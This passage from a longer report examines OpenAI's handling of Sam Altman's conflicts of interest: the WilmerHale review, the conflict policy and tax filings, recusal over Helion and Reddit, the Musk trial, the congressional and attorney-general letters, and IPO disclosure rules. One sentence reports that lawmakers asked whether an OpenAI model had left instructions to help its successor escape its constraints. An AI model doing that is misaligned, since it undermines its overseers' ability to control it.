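On 8 December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The board then had three members: Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. D'Angelo had voted to remove Altman. When OpenAI announced the results on 8 March 2024, it did not name the committee's members.

The firm mainly reviewed Altman's dismissal as chief executive and the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board. It also considered management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and others it found during the review. Its lawyers held dozens of interviews, including with former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

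WilmerHale concluded that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It also found that their public statement, which accused him of not being consistently candid, had accurately described their reasons, though this finding does not establish whether the accusation was true.

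OpenAI published only a summary, which did not explain what had caused the loss of trust (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*).

The summary does not mention Altman's investments or the OpenAI Startup Fund. WilmerHale's mandate was broad enough to include both, and its lawyers probably heard about the fund, since the former directors had complained about it. But OpenAI has not disclosed whether the lawyers examined any deal with a company Altman owned shares in. They found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about OpenAI's finances, but that finding is about the former directors' motives and does not show that Altman's investments were free of conflicts.

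### The March 2024 measures

The board announced four changes along with the results. It adopted new corporate governance guidelines. Such guidelines usually cover how a board chooses directors, judges their independence and evaluates the chief executive. The board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, but did not explain what had been wrong with the old one or what was different. It set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, and created more board committees, including one on mission and strategy.

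The audit committee, which consists only of independent directors, became responsible for overseeing the conflict policy. It also reviews and approves the charity's tax return before the other directors see it.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (October 2024) lists breaches of the conflict policy among the things employees should report. They can go to a manager, human resources, the legal department or the anonymous hotline. OpenAI forbids staff to retaliate or to try to identify an anonymous reporter. Some categories of complaint, which the policy does not list, go directly to the audit committee. This matters when the complaint is about the chief executive.

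The policy treats misconduct differently from disagreement with a business decision, which goes to the team responsible for that decision. For example, if an employee reported that Altman had taken part in a decision to buy shares in a company he partly owns when he should have stayed out of it, the complaint would be about misconduct. If the employee reported only that OpenAI was about to pay too much for the shares, the complaint might go back to the people arranging the deal, even though a bad price is often the first sign of a conflict that a junior employee can see.

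| Text | Is it public? |
|---|---|
| 2017 bylaws | Yes, through the California filing |
| Raising concerns policy | Yes, in full |
| WilmerHale's findings | OpenAI's summary only |
| Conflict-of-interest policy | No, but OpenAI describes how it monitors conflicts in its tax return |
| Corporate governance guidelines | No |
| Directors' disclosure forms and records of recusals | No, apart from what witnesses described in court |

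The House Oversight Committee asked OpenAI for the conflict policy in 2026.

### How OpenAI describes its monitoring of conflicts

A US charity that tells the IRS it enforces a conflict-of-interest policy must use Schedule O of Form 990 to explain how. OpenAI's explanation changed after the reforms.

| Tax year | How OpenAI monitored conflicts | Public access to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The secretary reminded directors and officers each year and answered questions | On request |
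| 2023 | The same | Only if the law requires it |
| 2024 | Directors and officers must disclose potential conflicts, confirm each year that they have complied with the policy and fill in a disclosure form; the audit committee oversees the policy | Only if the law requires it |

As written, the 2024 procedure is clearly better. It requires each person to answer in writing, and it gives responsibility to directors instead of an official who worked for the company most of the week. But the change may be smaller than the table suggests. In its return for 2023, OpenAI answered "Yes" when asked whether directors had to disclose their interests every year and whether it enforced the policy consistently. If those answers were right, some form of annual disclosure existed before the reforms, and OpenAI left it out of its explanation.

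A charity that takes the usual extension has until mid-November to file its return for the previous calendar year, so the 2025 return should become available around the end of 2026. It will be the first to cover the reorganised company.

### Why OpenAI reports no business with insiders

In its tax returns for both 2023 and 2024, OpenAI answered "No" to three questions about whether it had done business with directors and officers, with their relatives, or with companies in which insiders together hold more than 35%. Yet in 2024 it made agreements with Reddit and Helion, and Altman had a large stake in both companies.

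The likely explanation is that for-profit companies under the charity signed both agreements, and the questions do not cover them. OpenAI listed 13 such companies in its return for 2024, up from six the year before. It must name them but does not have to report their deals with companies its directors own.

The answers would probably have been "No" even if the charity had signed, because Altman owned less than 35% of both Reddit and Helion. So the answers are probably accurate, but they contain almost no information about the deals that worry critics.

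OpenAI also tells the IRS that contracts between the charity and its for-profit companies must be on arm's-length terms, meaning terms that unrelated parties would accept, or on terms better for the charity. This rule prevents a subsidiary from overcharging the charity, but it does not apply to a contract between the subsidiary and Helion.

### Do the other directors know about the conflict?

Recusal works only if someone reports the conflict. The best evidence that this happened before 2024 comes from Shivon Zilis, who testified that the board considered a large agreement to buy energy from Helion, in which Altman and Brockman had financial interests. Wang reports that they disclosed those interests and did not vote. Zilis left the board on 25 February 2023, so the discussion took place under the old policy. The agreement was probably the proposal that Altman says he took to the board in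 late 2022.

Serious failures also occurred under the old policy. Former directors say Altman never told them he owned the Startup Fund, and Zilis hid her relationship with Musk for months. Both would have faced direct questions on an annual form. Such a form makes people less likely to leave something out by mistake, and it makes deliberate omissions easier to punish because the person has signed a false statement.

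A yearly form is less useful for someone with investments in more than 400 companies, because a startup that has nothing to do with OpenAI in January may be bidding for a contract with it in June. OpenAI could check each new supplier, customer or acquisition target against directors' holdings before talks begin, but it has not said whether it does. Taylor's testimony that Altman was forthright with him suggests that disclosure has improved, though only the audit committee can compare Altman's forms with what he owned.

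### Does the conflicted person really withdraw?

Zilis was uneasy about the Helion proposal even though Altman and Brockman did not vote on it. Helion had not shown that it could produce fusion energy at scale, and she thought the deal was unusual compared with others the board had considered. She still works for one of Musk's companies, so the jury had reason to treat her criticism with caution. But part of her account helps Altman, which makes it more credible.

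Altman's definition of recusal makes her concern easier to understand. It covers only the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms, so Ana could recommend her own firm, help write the specification for the museum's roof and bargain over the price, as long as she left the room for the vote.

Altman's conduct has been consistent with this narrow definition. He took part in the Reddit negotiations and proposed the Helion investment that OpenAI later rejected. The definition also does not cover what happens after a contract is signed. OpenAI can cancel some or all of its Cerebras order if the chips arrive late, and a Cerebras shareholder should not make that decision.

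Altman's side denies that he did anything improper. His lawyers filed a brief calling the cross-examination "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*. Altman said he joined the Reddit talks because the board wanted the person who knew the most about the dispute, which is a reasonable argument for some flexibility.

The policy's text would settle much of this disagreement. If it defines recusal as Altman did, he complied with it, but the policy is weak. If it requires a conflicted person to stay out of negotiations, his role in the Reddit deal needed an exception, and the board's records should show who granted it and why.

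### Are the remaining directors free to refuse?

OpenAI's rejection of Altman's $500 million Helion proposal is the strongest evidence that it can turn him down. The audit committee's independence and the wealth of several directors also help.

Altman still has some influence over the people who judge his conflicts. He was one of the charity's nine directors at the end of 2024. The directors elect one another, so he had a vote on who joined the board and who stayed. OpenAI has not said whether he abstains when the board considers the members of its audit committee. A director who often objected to his deals would have reason to care about his vote, though one vote in nine does not give him control.

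The events of 2023 may matter more. Four directors voted to remove Altman, and three of them lost their seats within two weeks. The new board then expressed "full confidence" in him. Its members can overrule him on a contract without risking anything similar, because employees are unlikely to threaten to resign over a supplier. They may find it much harder to discipline him for breaking the conflict policy, since the most serious penalty is removal, which nearly destroyed the company in 2023.

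Critics also object that the same people run the charity and the business. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that grades OpenAI's first year under its agreements with the attorneys general, concludes that the company met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The objection matters when the charity's mission conflicts with investors' returns, but it has less bearing on Altman's investments. Serving on both boards does not give a director a stake in Helion, and both the charity and the business lose if OpenAI overpays for electricity.

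### How many conflicts can recusal handle?

A board can handle many conflicts if they are spread across different decisions. If each of nine directors had to sit out one decision in ten, and their conflicts were unrelated, at least six would still be available for more than 99% of decisions.

OpenAI's conflicts are more concentrated. Several directors have interests connected with data centres, electricity or the price of AI models, so a single decision can affect many of them at once. Altman's conflicts also arise mainly in his job as chief executive, where he is harder to replace than a single director's vote, which OpenAI can replace fairly easily.

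The number of companies is therefore a poor measure of the problem. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk's lawyers highlighted Altman's interests in Stripe, Cerebras and Helion. Recusal is probably adequate for Stripe and Cerebras, but Helion is a much harder case because almost any long-term decision about electricity may affect its prospects.

### Selling the shares or using a blind trust

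Selling a stake removes the financial interest completely, so nobody has to monitor recusals. This is practical for publicly traded shares, such as those in Cerebras. Selling the Helion stake would be much harder, and Altman would probably face a large tax bill. If an executive sells after a deal has raised the share price, as may have happened with Reddit, the sale prevents future conflicts but lets the executive keep any gain from the deal.

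In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages the assets and does not tell the owner what they are. The arrangement works best if the trustee can sell the original investments and buy others. After a year or two, the owner no longer knows whether a decision would benefit companies held in the trust.

A trust could suit the hundreds of small stakes in Altman's portfolio, though many are in private companies that a trustee could not sell quickly. It would do little about the conflict from his Helion stake, because Altman would know that he had put nearly 30% of the company into the trust and would probably learn from the news if the trustee sold it. The trustee could still vote the shares without consulting him, which would reduce his influence over Helion.

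A blind trust also makes disclosure harder, because Altman could not list holdings he did not know about. The trustee would have to report them confidentially to the audit committee, which could then keep him out of a deal. But telling him why would reveal what the trust owned, so the committee might have to assign some decisions to other executives without giving a reason.

### Publishing the policy

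Publishing the policy would put almost no burden on OpenAI and would let outsiders compare the rules with Altman's account of recusal. OpenAI's reply that it follows industry standards is fair for a private company but less convincing for one controlled by a charity, especially since the charity used to promise access.

A short annual report would be more useful than the policy alone, which would not show whether anyone follows it. The report could list each deal with a company in which a director had a significant interest, and say who negotiated the deal and which directors approved it. OpenAI could leave out prices and other commercial secrets. It already published much of this information when it announced its purchase of Software Applications in 2025.

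A stock market listing would require OpenAI to disclose some of this. Both main US exchanges require listed companies to publish a code of conduct that addresses conflicts, and the New York Stock Exchange also requires them to publish their governance guidelines. SEC rules require a listed company to report deals above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest, and to describe how it reviews such deals. But an interest generally does not count if it comes only from a stake of less than 10% in the other company. A large purchase from Helion would therefore appear in OpenAI's filings, while the Reddit deal probably would not have, because Altman and his affiliates owned 8.7% of Reddit. OpenAI disclosed more when it announced that deal than the SEC rule would have required.

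### Paying Altman in OpenAI shares

In an interview that Vanity Fair published on 5 October 2026, Altman said he wished he had taken equity in OpenAI. He said he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment, as Dina reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (2026). He called having no equity a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people do not think about money that way.

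When a chief executive has no obvious financial reason to do a job, people look for a hidden one, and Altman's outside investments are a likely candidate. Equity in OpenAI could ease that suspicion. It would also make him lose money when OpenAI overpays a company he has invested in, though how much this helps depends on the size of each outside stake.

Suppose OpenAI gave Altman 5% of its shares and then overpaid a supplier by $100 million, with the whole sum going to the supplier's shareholders. He would lose $5 million through OpenAI.

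| Supplier | Altman's share | Gain through the supplier | Net result with 5% of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | 29.6% | $29.6 million | Gains $24.6 million |
| Reddit in 2024, counting his affiliates' shares as his | 8.7% | $8.7 million | Gains $3.7 million |
| Cerebras | 0.05% | $0.05 million | Loses about $5 million |

Giving Altman equity in OpenAI works well as a remedy for the Cerebras conflict, which was already minor, but badly for the Helion one. He would need to own almost 30% of OpenAI, more than the Foundation received in the reorganisation, to lose as much as he gained if OpenAI overpaid Helion.

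Equity might still discourage him, because a scandal could lower the value of his stake. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, a 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion, so a 1% fall in the company's value would cost him over $400 million, far more than he would gain in any row of the table. But that might not deter him from a deal as large as the rejected Helion investment, which would have made him an estimated $8.7 billion richer on paper. If OpenAI had lost the entire $500 million investment, his 5% share of the loss would have been $25 million.

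The law probably would not prevent a grant to Altman. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* notes that a charity's directors may not take a share of its earnings for themselves. However, a charity's business can pay its executives reasonably. OpenAI reported that three of the current or former directors and officers listed in its 2024 return had profit-sharing interests in a related company. The Foundation's other directors would have to approve Altman's grant without him and show that his total pay was reasonable.

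The main objection to giving Altman equity is that it would create a new conflict between his financial interests and the charity's mission. If a three-month safety delay reduced OpenAI's value by 2%, a 5% stake would lose about $850 million. Altman told Vanity Fair that the mission will come first even if the share price "falls a lot", but that promise is easier to keep for someone who owns almost no shares.

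The board could reduce both problems by offering a much smaller grant on condition that Altman sell his stakes in OpenAI's business partners, or give up future gains on any he cannot sell. Without that condition, OpenAI would add a conflict over safety and leave his largest commercial conflict mostly intact.

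## Scrutiny by a court, Congress and state attorneys general

Within five days in May 2026, a House committee, ten state attorneys general and a lawyer in a federal trial questioned how OpenAI handles Altman's outside investments. Nobody has since officially found his dealings proper or improper. The trial produced the most evidence, because a court can order people to hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

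### Musk's claims

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its first years. In August 2024 he sued the organisation, Altman and Brockman in a federal court in California, and he added Microsoft as a defendant that November.

Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. If a donor gave Ana's museum $1 million to run a free children's gallery and the museum spent it on a profitable restaurant, the donor could argue that the museum broke the terms of the gift. Musk said he had given money to a nonprofit that would control any business it created, and that Altman and Brockman had let the business take over to enrich themselves. OpenAI said his gifts came without conditions. Sam Teller, Musk's former chief of staff, testified that he had not heard of any, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, a log of the trial.

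Musk also claimed unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. His lawyer, Steven Molo, cited an entry in Brockman's private journal about gaining as much as $1 billion if OpenAI became a for-profit company. In a third claim, Musk accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust. That claim would fail if the claims against OpenAI failed.

Musk's complaint accused Altman of self-dealing, alleging that he had directed OpenAI towards deals with companies he partly owned, including Helion, according to Wieder, in *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*. At the trial, Molo used the list of Altman's holdings to argue that Altman had profited from his position. But the jury did not have to decide whether OpenAI had overpaid anyone. Molo accused Altman of having an "obvious conflict" over Reddit,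 but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, instructed jurors not to treat lawyers' statements as facts.

Musk asked for about $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal from his job and the board, and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

### Why the claims failed

OpenAI argued that any harm to Musk had happened too long ago for him to sue. The time limit was two or three years, depending on the claim. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. OpenAI's lawyers said Musk had known about and supported its plans for a for-profit business, and sued only once OpenAI had become a strong competitor to his AI company, xAI.

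On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers, but she adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. She said so much evidence supported the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". The Decoder (2026) reports that, according to the verdict form, the jurors answered only questions about the time limits and did not rule on the accusations themselves.

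The finding has little bearing on Altman's investments. OpenAI made its agreements with Reddit and Helion in 2024, after all three cut-off dates, so those dates would not have ruled out a lawsuit about either deal. Musk's case was mainly about turning a charity into a business, so the court did not judge those deals.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling created "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No press report appears to confirm that he has filed the appeal. Winning would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence. If he won, the likely result would be further proceedings in the trial court, not a ruling that Altman had dealt improperly with Helion or Reddit.

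### The House Oversight Committee's letter

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026 that the committee was investigating whether people use nonprofits' capital to inflate the value of startups. A charity could do this by paying a high price for a few shares in a startup partly owned by one of the charity's directors.

Comer asked for a briefing by 22 May from OpenAI's chief legal officer, general counsel or another officer responsible for the audit committee that reviews conflicts. He also asked for all documents and communications since 2015 about that committee and OpenAI's past and present conflict policies, by the same date. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reports that Comer's committee demanded Altman's testimony, but Comer did not ask him to testify in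 the letter.

The documents would be more useful than the briefing, in which a company lawyer would describe how directors supervise the lawyer's own chief executive. The documents could show how OpenAI defines recusal and whether the audit committee knew that Altman had joined the Reddit negotiations.

Comer's theory fits OpenAI imperfectly. His main example is a $500 million investment in Helion that OpenAI rejected. The money would probably have come from OpenAI's business, which raised most of its funds from investors, not donors. A bad investment would still have hurt the charity as a large shareholder, but less directly than the phrase "funds donated for charitable purposes" implies. Comer also relied on press reports that directors dismissed Altman in 2023 because they knew too little about his investments. The former directors' testimony suggests that this was at most one of several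 reasons.

There is no public record that OpenAI gave the briefing or handed over the documents, but companies often answer such letters privately, so this does not mean that it refused. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Wieder's request for comment. Comer's letter was a request, not a subpoena. The committee can issue subpoenas, and the House can vote to hold someone who defies one in contempt, but there is no sign that the inquiry has reached that stage.

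Comer will lose the chairmanship in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House. Robert Garcia, who received a copy of the letter as the committee's senior Democrat, is expected to replace him. Garcia has begun by writing to 12 people close to President Trump, according to CBS News' *Top Oversight Democrat sends letters to 12 people close to Trump* (2026). House Democrats have shown more interest in OpenAI's safety record than in its directors' investments. In August 2026 they sent the company 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints, according to Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026). They also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but could not arrange this while in the minority.

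House investigations formally end with each Congress, so Garcia would have to restart the conflicts inquiry to continue it. The committee can publish what it learns and propose laws, but it cannot punish anyone for a conflict of interest. Congress could, for example, require charities to report insiders' deals with for-profit companies the charities control. Form 990 does not currently cover most of these deals.

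### The attorneys general's letter to the SEC

On 12 May, the day Altman testified, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine other Republican attorneys general wrote to Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. They asked him to examine OpenAI's filings closely before it sold shares to the public. The other nine represent Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*.

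State attorneys general accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest" and argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares, as Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reports. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, in proportion to each company's value. If OpenAI joined a major index, pension funds that invest this way would have to buy its shares whether or not their managers trusted Altman.

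The direct cost of a bad deal to those funds would be small. Suppose a pension fund has $10 billion in an index whose companies are worth $50 trillion in total, and OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion of that. The fund would own about $250 million of OpenAI, or less if the index counted only the shares available to the public. If OpenAI then lost $500 million on a company Altman partly owned, the fund's share of the loss would be about $100,000. Investors could lose far more if a scandal over conflicts forced Altman out or made other investors doubt OpenAI's accounts.

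The letter is not binding. The SEC can demand changes to a company's filings and delay a sale of shares until the company makes them, and it can subpoena documents if it suspects fraud. But it reviews whether investors have the facts, not whether a contract was wise. The attorneys general wanted more, writing that the commission "must not permit that apparent misconduct to persist". The SEC declined to comment to Reuters, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Bloomberg Law. Bret Taylor told the court that Altman was "transparent" and had recused himself from the Helion discussions, which answers part of the accusation, but Altman had still proposed the $500 million investment.

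The ten states wrote to a federal agency about Altman's investments rather than issuing subpoenas, which state attorneys general can do. Several attorneys general issued subpoenas in June 2026 in a separate investigation into the safety of ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI said it would respond "constructively", according to AP.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has more direct power over conflicts on OpenAI's boards, because he supervises the charity and can enforce the 2025 agreement. On 6 May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked him to revisit that agreement in light of the trial evidence. Two of its members, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), report in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that his office confirmed an "ongoing investigation" into OpenAI when they requested public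 records. They do not say what he is investigating, which could as easily be user safety as directors' conflicts.

### Motives behind the inquiries

OpenAI says Musk's lawsuit was an attempt to slow its growth and help xAI. In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked why Musk had set up xAI as a for-profit company if he believed AGI belonged in a nonprofit. Musk's lawyers had said he would give any damages to OpenAI's charity, but Gonzalez Rogers did not let them make this point to the jury. When Molo told jurors "we are not asking for money", she made him choose between retracting the statement and dropping the claim for billions of dollars.

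Even if Musk had given the damages away, xAI would have gained from a ruling that removed Altman or stopped OpenAI from raising money as a business, so OpenAI is right that Musk had a commercial motive. That motive does not make the evidence about Altman's holdings less reliable, because Altman confirmed much of it under oath.

Politics may have influenced the two letters. Republicans wrote both during the trial, and Musk was a major donor to Republican campaigns in 2024. No public evidence shows that he asked for either one. Comer said he wanted to protect charitable money, and the attorneys general said they wanted to protect public employees' pensions. Unions and charities in EyesOnOpenAI have made similar demands, including in their own letter to the SEC, so Musk's political allies are not the only ones concerned about OpenAI's conflicts. About a week before the attorneys general wrote,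 SOC Investment Group also sent the SEC a letter asking it to look carefully at the finances of Musk's own company SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

### What a prospectus must reveal

A company that wants to sell shares on a US stock market must publish a prospectus, a document describing its business, finances and risks. Investors can sue the company and its directors if the prospectus is misleading. Like listed companies, it must also disclose deals with insiders, under Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K (eCFR, *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*). The rule covers deals above $120,000 involving directors, executives, their close relatives, or owners of more than 5% of the company. The company must name the person, explain their interest, and give the approximate value of the deal and of the person's share in it.

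The exemption for stakes below 10% also covers a seat on the other company's board, with or without such a stake. The 10% limit applies to the combined stakes of all the company's insiders and their families. The exemption does not protect a director who runs the other company.

| Company | Insider's connection | Must OpenAI report its dealings? |
|---|---|---|
| Helion | Altman owns nearly 30% | Yes, including deals still under negotiation |
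| Reddit, 2024 | Altman and his affiliates owned 8.7% | Probably not, unless other insiders and relatives owned another 1.3% |
| Cerebras | Altman and Brockman each held less than 0.1% in May 2026 | Not because of those stakes alone |
| Merge Labs | Altman is a director, reportedly without shares | Probably not, if the board seat is his only interest |
| Quora and Sierra | D'Angelo and Taylor run them | Yes, if their interest is material |

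A prospectus for a first listing must cover the last three full financial years and the period since. If OpenAI lists in 2027 after completing its 2026 accounts, the prospectus will have to go back to January 2024, early enough to include the first Helion agreement. If OpenAI waits until 2028, it could leave out deals completed in 2024.

OpenAI would have to describe how it reviews these deals and identify any reportable deal that its policy did not cover or for which it did not follow the policy. These disclosures would give outsiders their first official account of whether Altman's dealings with Helion complied with OpenAI's rules.

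### Where the share offering stands

OpenAI submitted a draft IPO filing to the SEC on 8 June 2026, about four weeks after the letter from the attorneys general. The draft is confidential, so SEC staff can ask for changes before investors see it. OpenAI must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. When it submitted the draft, OpenAI said a listing "may be a while" because some things were easier to do as a private company (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*).

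In September OpenAI ruled out listing in 2026, citing concern about AI safety (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). By December it expected to list in the first half of 2027. It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had cut both figures because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

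The SEC may relax its disclosure rules before then. A proposal from May 2026 would give newly listed companies of any size at least five years of the lighter requirements that now apply to smaller ones, according to the pay consultancy FW Cook. Under Item 404, smaller companies must still report deals with insiders, but they do not have to describe how they review those deals or disclose when they did not follow their review policy. In November the SEC also proposed new rules on executive pay, and its *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) lists Item 404 among the provisions it would amend.

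The November proposal is not final, and companies must still follow the existing rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). But if the SEC adopts the May proposal before OpenAI lists, investors could learn from the prospectus that Altman has a large interest in Helion but not whether OpenAI followed its conflict policy when dealing with Helion.
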